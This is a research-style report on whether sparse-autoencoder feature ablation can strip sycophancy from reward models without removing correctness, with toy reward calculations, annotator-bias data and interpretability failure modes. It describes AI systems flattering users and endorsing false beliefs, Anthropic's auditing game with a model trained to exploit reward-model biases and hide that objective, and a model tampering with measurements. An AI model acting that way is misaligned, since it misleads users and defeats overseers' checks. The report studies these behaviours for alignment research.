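*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which uses the benchmark, describes two relevant differences between it and SHIFT. First, the benchmark chooses features with a probe trained on labels for the unwanted concept, so the researcher has to know the cue in advance. SHIFT's one clear advantage over word deletion is that it doesn't require this. Second, the benchmark leaves out retraining. By the same formula, retraining raises the score in the Gemma experiment of Marks and colleagues from 0.30 after ablation alone to 1.00.

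*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports low scores on this test for a widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Across five runs, the average score was 0.17 when 10 features were ablated and 0.35 when 500 were, so ablating 500 features closed only about a third of the gap.

Chanin also found that the test is a poor guide to which SAEs are better:

- With 500 features ablated, scores fell as the SAEs went through training, as though an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. With 10 features ablated, this happened for two of the four SAEs in one comparison.
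- Two SAEs had to differ by 0.09 with 500 features ablated, or by 0.03 with 10, before a single run of each could reliably separate them.
- On artificial data, where the true features are known, scores with many features ablated were negatively correlated with the quality of the SAE.

He concluded that researchers should not use the test to evaluate SAEs. It was still used that way in 2026, for instance in *Aligned Training*, which compares methods of training SAEs on Pythia and Gemma. Because the test ranks SAEs incorrectly, a rising score is not good evidence of progress towards separating concepts, though this doesn't prove that ablation fails to separate them. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge in *SAEBench* that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of its tasks.

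### Stereotypes without gendered words

Word deletion would not have worked in Shan and Mueller's experiments. One of their prompts lists eight professions, such as "nurse" and "engineer", for the model to label male or female. The prompt has no pronouns to delete, and deleting "nurse" would remove the word the model has to label. The goal is to stop the model from labelling professions by stereotype while preserving its ability to label first names, where the association with gender or race is real.

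They measured stereotyping by how far the model's labels for professions departed from an even split, using a quantity called KL divergence:

KL = sum over labels c of P(c) × log(P(c) / R(c))

P(c) is the share of answers that used label c, and R(c) is the share c would have in an even split. KL is 0 when P and R match. With two labels and natural logarithms, its maximum is about 0.69.

For each task, Shan and Mueller ablated the 100 features per layer with the strongest attribution scores. For gender, they chose the features using the names task, and ablation lowered the divergence for professions by 6%, from 0.686 to 0.644. Accuracy on names rose slightly, from 87.3% to 88.0%. If they used natural logarithms, these divergences mean that the model gave almost every profession a single gender before ablation and mostly still did afterward. This fits their report that nearly all professions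 had the same divergence before and after.

The effect was larger for race. Stereotyping fell by 34%, and accuracy on names dropped from 94.9% to 92.9%. For education, the measure was how far the model's answers were from American labour statistics on the qualifications people in each job hold. Ablation increased this distance by 75.5% because the model began to answer "Bachelor" for most professions. Ablating features chosen by correlation reduced it by about 31%.

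Ablating the attribution features also raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, by 30% on average. Much of the increase came from untidy formatting, since 92.5% of the labels were still valid. The results also depended on the form of the prompt. When the model had to write the label before the profession instead of after it, ablating these features did little to reduce stereotyping.

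The strongest features activated on formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language, and most of the features had no obvious connection to gender or race. This is the best evidence among these studies that ablating SAE features can change more than a model's response to particular words. It also suggests that a person following SHIFT's second step might have trouble recognising such features as the source of a stereotype. Shan and Mueller compared only ways of choosing SAE features, so a simpler intervention, such as an instruction in the prompt, might have worked as well.

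### Choosing which concepts to separate

In 2025, Hua and colleagues noted that researchers had begun to move beyond the biographies, citing the work on product reviews and concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt and colleagues, 2025). This second method removes the directions for unwanted concepts from a language model's activations during fine-tuning, so that the model learns the task without relying on them. Because it acts on directions, it could in principle remove concepts that no word list covers. Hua and colleagues found these results promising but described the settings as "fairly toy".

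They argued more broadly that researchers had concentrated on how well a method separates two concepts and had given too little thought to which concepts are worth separating. The usual pairs are gender and profession, sentiment and product category, or two facts about a place. One test in *SAEBench*, as Karvonen and colleagues describe it, is to make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. Success at this would be a technical achievement, but no developer needs to separate those facts to make an AI system safer.

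Hua and colleagues gave sycophancy and correctness in reward models as an example of a pair of concepts that would matter. They thought the methods were already good enough to try on such concepts, and that advanced AI might arrive too soon for researchers to keep practising on easy ones. Their standard for success was that SHIFT should beat word deletion and linear probes, preferably by enough to justify the expense of training SAEs.

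## Why is sycophancy harder to separate from correctness than gender from profession?

A person's gender doesn't determine their profession. If a researcher removes every trace of gender from a female professor's biography, the text still contains evidence that she is a professor. Agreement and correctness are more closely connected, because once a user has stated a belief, an answer that agrees with it is correct exactly when the user is right.

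### One fault in four cases

Suppose a user asks a question with two possible answers, such as whether Georgia or California grows more peaches, and states a belief. The model's answer either agrees or disagrees with the user.

| | Answer agrees with the user | Answer disagrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | Correct | Wrong (a needless correction) |
| User is wrong | Wrong (sycophancy) | Correct |

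Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. A reward model that penalised all agreement would therefore reduce sycophancy but favour responses that contradict users who are right.

The table amounts to a multiplication. Let u be 1 if the user is right and −1 if the user is wrong, and let a be 1 if the answer agrees and −1 if it disagrees. Correctness is then

c = u × a

where 1 means correct and −1 means wrong. Suppose every comparison in a training set offers one agreeing and one disagreeing answer, and users are right in a share p of them. The correlation between agreement and correctness is 2p − 1. If users are right 90% of the time, it is 0.8. It reaches 1 if users are always right, which gives an ambiguous set, and falls to 0 only if they are wrong half the time. To break the link between gender and profession, Marks and colleagues only had to choose biographies of different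 people. A developer who wants to break this link has to find many more users who are mistaken, and has to know that they are mistaken.

A list of words cannot identify sycophancy, whereas the word "she" indicates a woman in almost any biography. "Yes, that's right" is correct when the user has named California and sycophantic when the user has named Georgia. Some sycophantic answers do use stock phrases, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), suggests that simple penalties can deal with those. But the survey also describes a deeper form, in which the model argues for the user's belief and omits the counterevidence without ever saying that it agrees. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a model can be polite without endorsing a false premise, so a test that looks for agreeable language may also count good answers as sycophantic.

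The closest equivalent to deleting pronouns would be to delete the user's belief from the prompt before scoring the answer. This might work for "Which state grows the most peaches? I think it's Georgia." It wouldn't work if the user asks for comments on the belief itself, because nothing would be left to comment on. It would also remove information that should sometimes change the model's answer. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) treat a user's explanation of how a drug moves through the body as evidence, but "As a doctor, you should agree with me" as only pressure.

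The belief may not even be in the user's message. When Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, agreement unsupported by the facts rose in all 14 language models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points.

### A toy reward

A simple formula shows what ablation should do, and how it can go wrong. Suppose a reward model scores answers like this:

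r = 2 × correct + 3 × agrees

Each term is 1 if the answer has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The third column of this table gives the scores in the four cases, and the other two give the scores after different ablations.

| User | Answer | Original score | Agreement removed | Agreement and 1.5 of correctness removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Agrees, wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Disagrees, correct | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
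| Right | Agrees, correct | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Right | Disagrees, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the user is wrong, the sycophantic answer wins by 3 to 2 before ablation. If ablation removes exactly the agreement term, the correct answer wins by 2 to 0 whether the user is right or wrong, so the user's opinion no longer matters.

The last column shows what happens if the ablated feature also carries part of the correctness signal. Suppose ablating it removes 1.5 of the 2 points for a correct answer. The correct answer still wins, but only by 0.5. The ablation would look completely successful on a test that only counted which answer won. But if the reward model also gave 0.6 points for a confident tone, a confident wrong answer would now beat a plain correct one, which couldn't happen with a margin of 2.

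A worse case is a reward model that has learned nothing except agreement:

r = 5 × agrees

When the user is wrong, the sycophantic answer scores 5 before ablation and the other answer scores 0. After ablation, both score 0, so the reward model no longer favors either one.

Comparisons in which the user is always right can't rule this case out, because the score gap depends only on the sum of the reward model's weights on correctness and agreement. Correctness and agreement weights of 2 and 3, 5 and 0, or 0 and 5 all produce a gap of 5 points and fit the data equally well. Ablating agreement would moderately harm the first model when the user is right, would not harm the second, and would make the third useless.

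Even when scores tie, the activations may still contain evidence of correctness that the score doesn't use. Retraining the final layer could recover that evidence and break the tie, as it recovered evidence of profession in the Gemma experiment. Retraining is riskier for a reward model because of the labels.

### Labels that are wrong

Every label in the biographies is true, so retraining after ablation gave the classifier little reason to use any trace of gender that remained.

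In preference data, the label records which answer an annotator chose, and annotators sometimes choose the sycophantic one. Suppose they pick the correct answer 95% of the time when it agrees with the user, but only 60% of the time when it contradicts the user. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that annotators choose the first answer. If w_c is the weight on correctness and w_a the weight on agreement, then

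- with a right user, w_c + w_a = log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94
- with a wrong user, w_c − w_a = log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41

The solution is w_c = 1.67 and w_a = 1.27. These annotators prefer correct answers in both situations, yet the reward model that best fits their choices still gives a large bonus for agreement. The bonus is positive whenever annotators choose correct answers more reliably if those answers agree with the user.

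The reward model's sycophancy in this example accurately reflects how the annotators choose. If a developer ablates the agreement term, the model predicts that annotators will choose the correct answer 84% of the time in both situations, which fits their choices less well than before. Retraining on the same comparisons then trains the model to use any trace of agreement the ablation missed. Held-out comparisons from the same annotators would also be a misleading test, because the ablated model would fit them worse even though its scores follow the truth more closely.

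Shapira and colleagues work out when such a bias is strong enough for agreeing with a false belief to score higher on average than correcting it. If the reward model can match the annotators' choices exactly, this happens when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one is positive. In the example it is −0.41, so the correction still scores higher on average. Agreeing answers can win more often than not and still have a negative average log-odds, because a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. For example, if agreeing answers have a 60% chance of winning in nine pairings and a 1% chance in a tenth, they win 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds is slightly negative.

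They suggest two reasons why annotators might favour agreement. An agreeing answer may feel more supportive, even to an annotator who doesn't share the user's belief, or the annotator may have the same misconception and think the wrong answer is right. They conjecture that the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person certainly holds the belief.

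Using an AI model as the annotator doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The judge's instructions for "social harmony" were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, with a judge that emphasised the value and another with a judge that favoured its opposite. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% in the first group and 36.9% in the second, and was higher in the first group for all 20 values. But they had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising the value led to more unwarranted agreement in some cases and less in others.

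### How often annotators reward agreement

Sharma and colleagues provided the main early evidence in 2023. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then predicted the human choices with a formula much like the toy reward:

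P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer has more of the feature, and each α is that feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the first. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

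No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Moving from 50% to 56% corresponds to a weight of about 0.24, far below the weight of 3 in the toy reward. The analysis also doesn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong. If most users were right, part of the apparent preference for agreement could be a preference for correct answers that GPT-4's truthfulness ratings missed.

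To study this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it. The model's judgments matched human ones on about 92% of validation examples. They studied three datasets, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries.

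| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable (%) | Equally agreeable (%) | Chosen answer less agreeable (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate. In HH-RLHF, the preference gap is 14.5 points when the user makes a valid factual claim and 3.4 points when the user makes an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern, with gaps of 14.2 and 23.4 points respectively. In Community Alignment, the gaps are 4.1 and −2.3 points, so annotators slightly preferred answers that resisted the invalid claims.

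The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues, since Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts. But it is only weak evidence for it, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers.

These results weaken the idea that annotators simply like flattery. They don't make it easier for ablation to separate sycophancy from correctness, because a dataset full of valid claims can teach a reward model to value agreement even if annotators chose the agreeing answers for good reasons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it by training models on the human comparisons.

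### How often reward models reward agreement

Sharma and colleagues also optimised answers against the preference model (another name for a reward model) used to train Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They made a less sycophantic version of the model by adding text to its input in which the user asks for truthful answers. Best-of-N sampling with this version produced more truthful answers. Both versions had the same weights, so the original must have been able to detect truth to some degree without giving it enough influence on the score. This is encouraging for ablation, which can only help if a correctness signal remains after the sycophancy features are removed.

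An incident at OpenAI shows how much the choice of reward can matter in a product. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. As quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the influence of its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder reported that ChatGPT's memory feature had made the effect stronger and that OpenAI had no targeted tests for excessive agreeableness.

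The people giving those ratings were judging answers to their own messages, which is again the situation that worried Shapira and colleagues. The account also shows that a reward signal can work against sycophancy. But it is a company's explanation of its own mistake, and several things changed at once, so we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed.

More recently, Shapira and colleagues measured the scores directly, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. In best-of-N sampling, increasing N made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

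Some of those failures may simply reflect a lack of knowledge. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ruled this out by keeping only questions on which the reward model scored the correct option highest when the user made no suggestion. They then added a right or wrong suggestion to the user's message and measured how often the reward model favoured it. The last two columns of this table convert those two rates into the weights of the toy formula, using the same arithmetic as in the annotator example, and are not results from the paper.

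| Reward model | Agrees with wrong user (%) | Agrees with right user (%) | Implied weight on correctness | Implied weight on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The translation is rough because the rates count questions instead of annotators' choices and many questions have more than two options, but it still helps distinguish the models. AllenAI-Llama-8B is close to the toy reward, with strong preferences for both correctness and agreement. A developer who tested it only with users who were right would think it the best of the five. DeBERTa, the oldest, agrees about equally often with right and wrong users, so it resembles the reward model that has learned only agreement.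 Skywork-Llama-8B topped RewardBench2, a standard leaderboard for reward models, but still agreed with the wrong user on almost a third of questions whose answers it could otherwise identify.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the preference for agreement by deleting a single direction associated with it from the activations. The same technique had reduced biases involving length, answer position and expressions of uncertainty, while lowering average accuracy on RewardBench2 by less than one point. With agreement, they couldn't make the reward models favor agreement with wrong users less often without also reducing agreement with right users or causing some other harm. A clean removal would have brought agreement with wrong users to 0% and agreement with right users to 100%, because these reward models ranked the correct option first when the user suggested nothing. The result looks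 more like the toy case in which the ablated feature also carries part of the correctness signal. SAE features might still work better, since they could divide agreement more finely than one direction can.

### Factual, opinion and social sycophancy

So far, "wrong" has meant factually wrong. Researchers also use "sycophancy" for matters of opinion and for how a model treats the user personally, where it is harder to say what the correct answer is.

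| Kind | What the user offers | A typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | A claim that someone can check | Does the model give up a correct answer when the user objects? |
| Opinion | A view on politics or philosophy, for example | Does the model take whichever side the user takes? |
| Social | An account of the user's own conduct or feelings | Does the model excuse someone whom other people judged to be at fault? |

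Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, define opinion sycophancy as a model moving from a neutral position to endorsing the user's opinion as its own. This is a fault because the model changes position without being given a reason, whatever the merits of the opinion. They also found that one of the two language models they studied represents factual and opinion sycophancy quite differently, so a feature found with factual questions might not capture opinion sycophancy.

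Tests of social sycophancy need another substitute for truth. The ELEPHANT benchmark uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. It includes 2,000 posts where the community blamed the poster. For another 1,591 posts, it adds a version told from the other person's point of view. A model that absolves both sides of the same quarrel is sycophantic to at least one, and a researcher can tell this without deciding who was to blame.

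*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used all three kinds of test to find out when sycophancy appears in training. The tests were run on saved versions of models from three open families, with three to eight billion parameters. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons (three tests on each of three families), by an average of 4.2 points. Before that stage, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as after it.

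This seriously challenges the view that human preferences are the main source of sycophancy in assistants, and a perfect reward model might not be enough to remove it. It is weaker evidence about reward models themselves, because these model families learned directly from preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. Many of the example answers also came from larger models that had already been through preference training, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't trace this influence. Their findings suggest another difficulty for ablation, because a reward model starts out as a language model and may already have features for agreeing with users before it is trained on any comparisons.

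Agreeing with a user is sometimes appropriate, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues sort users' claims into seven groups instead of two. A claim can be valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested among experts, based on religion or values, or impossible for anyone else to verify, such as a report of a personal experience. They count an answer as sycophantic only if it fails to challenge a claim that calls for a challenge. If a user says that a film made her sad, an answer that accepts this is reasonable.

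A stated taste is the clearest example. Suppose a user says he hates coriander and asks for a curry recipe. No fact makes coriander right or wrong, so the correctness term in the toy reward is 0 for every recipe. A recipe without coriander gets 3 points for agreeing with him, and one with coriander gets none. Even a perfect ablation of the agreement term leaves both recipes at 0, so the reward model no longer favours the one without coriander.

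## What must hold for ablation to remove one concept and leave another?

Ablation subtracts the contribution of some chosen features from an activation. To remove agreement and leave correctness, that contribution has to match the part of the activation that represents agreement. This requires four conditions:

1. The SAE captures the concept, meaning that its features carry the part of the activation that represents it, rather than the reconstruction error.
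2. A judge can recognise those features among all the ones that influence the score.
3. Ablating them removes the whole concept, so the rest of the model can't recover it from what is left.
4. Ablating them removes nothing else that the model needs.

### Capturing the concept

Most SAEs are trained only to reconstruct activations accurately with few active features, so their training doesn't account for how much each part of an activation affects the model's output. Suppose an activation has length 10 and agreement contributes a component of length 0.1. An SAE that left out this component would lose only 0.01% of the activation's squared length, even if the reward model gave the component a large weight.

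Researchers can measure the effect of reconstruction error by replacing a language model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions, which makes the model worse at predicting text. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) reduced this drop in performance by 20–50% by training the SAE to match the model's output as well as its activations for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of the total. Several versions of the method gave similar gains, but the gains weren't additive when he combined them, so the versions were probably all correcting the same error. Reconstruction error affects reward models too, since reconstruction alone changed the scores in SteerRM.

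Rare concepts are at a further disadvantage because the error is an average over all tokens. A concept that appears on one token in a million barely affects it, and agreement with mistaken users is probably rare in general web text. But an SAE can learn rare concepts if it is large enough. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on text in which one document in 10,000 was an invented document about flaws in reward models. An SAE with a million features still learned features for these documents.

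Training a reward model may also change how the network represents a concept. If a developer reuses an SAE trained on the original language model, its features could then point in slightly wrong directions. If training turned the direction for agreement by 30 degrees, subtracting any amount of the old direction would leave at least half the length of the new one, since sin 30° = 0.5. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by training an SAE on their own reward model.

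Two experiments show that an SAE's training text makes a difference, but their results conflict on which text to use, and it isn't clear how much the choice matters for sycophancy. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected activations from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 2,000 reasoning solutions, half with high rewards and half with low ones. A public SAE trained on ordinary text for the same model had no feature that separated the two groups well enough to pass their threshold. An SAE trained on activations from such solutions had some, but they tested it on its training data.

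Marks, Treutlein and colleagues found the reverse. They first trained SAEs on a mixture in which 3.4% of the examples were chat data, but SAEs trained without the chat data learned better features for the reward-model flaws. This surprised them, and they suggested that even a little chat data might merge several distinct features of the assistant into one general "Assistant" feature. If so, training an SAE on conversations could merge features that a study of sycophancy needs to keep separate.

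### Recognising the feature

Samuel Marks, who led the work on SHIFT, has argued that judging features may sometimes be as hard as judging behaviour. For example, two classifiers could label statements as true or false, one by detecting whether a statement is true and the other by detecting whether smart humans would think it is true. They would agree on every statement that people can check reliably.

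Marks expects that SHIFT could find the features that influence the second classifier. But a person would struggle to judge them, because a feature for "true according to smart humans" would activate on nearly the same passages as a feature for "true", and the two would differ only where smart humans are wrong. A judge who saw the "true" feature activate on a statement they believed to be false might even decide that it was the faulty one. Judging the features would then be as hard as judging the classifier's behaviour.

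The biographies didn't have this problem, because anyone could see that a feature for "she" was about gender.

Sycophancy lies somewhere in between. A judge can check a claim about peaches, but may share the user's mistake about a disputed medical treatment and so label a sycophancy feature "correct answer".

#### Does labelling need outside examples?

A critic of SHIFT suspected that the researchers' feature labels depended on seeing male nurses and female professors in general text. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies would have been enough.

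His reply is convincing for pronouns but less so for sycophancy. If users are right in every passage, features for "agrees with the user" and "is correct" could activate on exactly the same answers, and a judge could not tell them apart without outside passages in which the user is mistaken.

#### Using a feature's role

One of the two ways Marks proposed around the recognition problem is to interpret a feature by its role in the model's computation, as well as by the text that activates it. For example, a feature that the model computes by comparing the answer with the user's claim is probably about agreement. One that it computes from the question and the answer, without the user's claim, is more likely to be about correctness. The SHIFT researchers automatically catalogued thousands of circuits (groups of features that work together), but Marks called the work "slapdash" and doubted that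 all the behaviours they had found were real.

A feature's apparent role also depends on the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tests whether attribution graphs, which map how strongly features influence one another, carry over from one SAE to another trained from a different random starting point. The transferred graph reproduced a 0.246 share of the original graph's squared size when a single new feature replaced each old one, and 0.568 when up to 32 new features could replace it together. So a circuit can partly reflect the SAE used to describe it as well as the model.

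Marks's other proposal is to choose problems where the unwanted features are easy to recognise. His example is measurement tampering, in which a model corrupts the measurements that people use to check on it. Suppose a classifier is meant to predict whether a diamond is still in a vault, but has learned to predict whether the cameras will show a diamond. The two predictions differ only when someone has tampered with the cameras. The faulty classifier has to represent the cameras on every input, which a good one needn't do, so to find the unwanted features a judge only has to recognise which ones are about cameras.

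The equivalent for sycophancy would be a feature for the user's opinion. When a user asks which state grows the most peaches and adds a guess, the guess has no bearing on which answer is correct. If a feature for the guess changes the score, the judge can call it irrelevant without knowing the answer. As with deleting the user's belief from the prompt, this works less well when the user asks for comments on the belief itself. A feature for how much the user knows is also ambiguous, because it should affect how an answer explains something but not which answer counts as true.

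### The auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game that is the best-known test of whether people can use SAE features to find an unwanted objective in a model. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model.

They called the objective "reward model sycophancy", but this report uses "sycophancy" differently. Their model did whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when it knew that users wouldn't want it. This is exploiting a reward model's biases rather than flattering a user. The model they investigated was also an assistant, not a reward model.

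To create this objective, the researchers wrote documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. After the model had learned about all 52 biases from the documents, the researchers trained it to exploit 47 of them. It then began to exploit the other five, which suggests it had learned the general objective rather than 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal the objective.

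| Team | What it could use | How it found the documents about biases | Hours of work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, SAEs | Inspected SAE features active on a prompt about concerning behaviour | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights, training data, SAEs | Catalogued odd behaviours, then found an SAE feature active on a list of them | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no SAEs | Wrote the openings of the model's answers to draw out clues, then searched the data | 6 | 10 |
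| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find them | 14+ | 70+ |

Team 1 was a single researcher who worked for 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features it activated. One of these features was also highly active on the invented documents, which explained the model's behavior.

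This was weaker evidence for SAEs than it first seemed. The organisers later used the same sentence as a query for semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query. The search used a small public model, with no access to the model under investigation, and ranked one of the invented documents 20th, so a patient reader would soon have found it. Team 3 had also succeeded without SAEs.

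SAEs worked in some cases where semantic search failed. The useful features were active when the model wrote a recipe with unnecessary chocolate, even though the recipe didn't mention reward models. Two of them were active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn in ordinary conversations. This suggests the features reflected something the model had learned, beyond a similarity between the prompt and the documents. The organisers concluded that SAEs can help with such audits in principle, but they would need more blind tests to be confident.

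The game suggests that people can recognize the feature for a bias, but the documents stated the biases openly, so the passages that most activated the feature practically labelled it. A reward model that learned sycophancy from thousands of annotators' choices has no such documents in its training data, so its sycophancy feature may be much harder to recognize.

Knowing what a feature represented also didn't reliably predict what changing it would do. For some of the biases, strengthening a feature for reward-model bias made the biased text less likely, and the researchers couldn't explain why. If a sycophancy feature had the same reversed effect, ablating it could make the reward model more sycophantic. SHIFT's ranking includes the direction of each feature's effect, so a developer should check that direction before removing anything.

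### Good reasoning or a finished answer?

A judge can also misread a feature when the feature tracks something that usually accompanies the wanted concept. Nagilla and colleagues examined this using their high-reward and low-reward solutions. The features they selected separated the two groups with a silhouette score of 0.79, compared with 0.005 for all 16,384 features. The score is close to 1 when examples lie much nearer to their own group than to the other, and near 0 when the groups overlap.

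The selected features may separate complete solutions from incomplete ones, rather than good reasoning from bad. 99% of the high-reward solutions put their final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones, and all of them had closed their reasoning section, compared with 83%. The high-reward solutions were also much longer.

Nagilla and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the text to see how much such differences could explain. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen good solution above a randomly chosen bad one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A classifier that used only length, the closed section and the boxed answer reached 0.70, though this varied widely between test splits. One that counted words and short phrases reached 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out data.

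They concluded that the separation came mostly from differences in completeness. Their tests show that completeness could account for much of the separation, but they don't show that each selected feature responds to completeness. To establish that, they would have to compare good and bad reasoning in equally complete solutions. They also ran each experiment only once, on small datasets.

A researcher looking for a correctness feature in a reward model could make the same mistake. If correct answers in the data are usually longer or better organised, a feature that tracks how complete an answer looks will seem to track correctness. The researcher might protect that feature and conclude that correctness had survived the ablation, when the reward model only preferred answers that looked complete.

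### Removing the whole concept

Splitting, absorption or backup routes may preserve the concept in features that a judge had no reason to remove, even if the judge labeled every feature correctly.

Splitting means an SAE uses several narrow features for one broad concept. *A is for Absorption* describes an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Ablating only the lowercase feature would leave the model able to recognise that "London" starts with L. A reward model's SAE might likewise have separate features for agreeing about facts and agreeing about politics. Splitting isn't a serious problem if the judge finds both features, since each has a clear meaning.

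Absorption is harder to notice. In the same study, a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S did not activate on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" activated instead, and it also encoded that the word starts with S. Its direction was about a fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S" as the main feature's, but it was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, ablating that feature no longer had much effect on the model's spelling.

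The sparsity penalty favors combining concepts into one feature. Suppose a word's activation has a "starts with S" component of strength 3 and a perpendicular "short" component of strength 4. Two separate features would have a total strength of 3 + 4 = 7, while a single feature pointing along the sum of the components would have a strength of only √(3² + 4²) = 5. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the single feature incurs a smaller penalty. Training a TopK SAE also favors the single feature, since the SAE can then use the spare feature for something else.

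A reward model's SAE might have a general feature for agreement and a specific one for confirming a user's medical diagnosis. If the specific feature has absorbed agreement, the general one will not activate on medical answers, and ablating it will not reduce medical sycophancy. SHIFT might still list the specific feature as influential, but the judge would see medical passages, decide the feature was relevant to the task, and keep it.

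*A is for Absorption* found feature absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The paper's measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes a case only when the main features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes their place.

Backup routes arise when a model can get the same information in more than one way. Suppose a reward model detects agreement through two features, A and B, each with a strength of 0 or 1, and adds a bonus of

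3 × max(A, B)

When both features are active, ablating either A or B alone leaves the bonus at 3. Only ablating both removes it. SHIFT measures each feature's effect separately, so an exact measurement would give each an effect of zero, and neither would reach the judge.

The biographies classifier shows little sign of such a backup. Ablating either the ten embedding features or the 45 later ones produced most of the improvement in profession accuracy. If the two sets had been interchangeable routes, removing only one would have changed very little. This is only slightly reassuring for reward models, which are deeper and have a more complicated task. A developer could check a reward model for a backup by training a new probe to detect agreement after the ablation. If the probe succeeds, the information is still there, although the reward model may not be using it. The developer should also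 probe later layers, because these can recompute agreement from the text.

### Removing nothing else

Because of absorption, ablation also damages the concept we want to keep. Ablating the "short" feature to remove the word would also remove part of the model's knowledge of how it is spelled. In the medical example, a judge who realised that the diagnosis feature carried agreement would have to either leave the sycophancy in place or remove some medical content along with the sycophancy.

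A feature can also mix two concepts when neither is a special case of the other. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that sparsity encourages a single composite feature for two factors that often occur together. If one feature carried both agreement and correctness, ablating it would lower the toy reward for correctly agreeing with a user from 5 points to 0, the same as for a needless correction.

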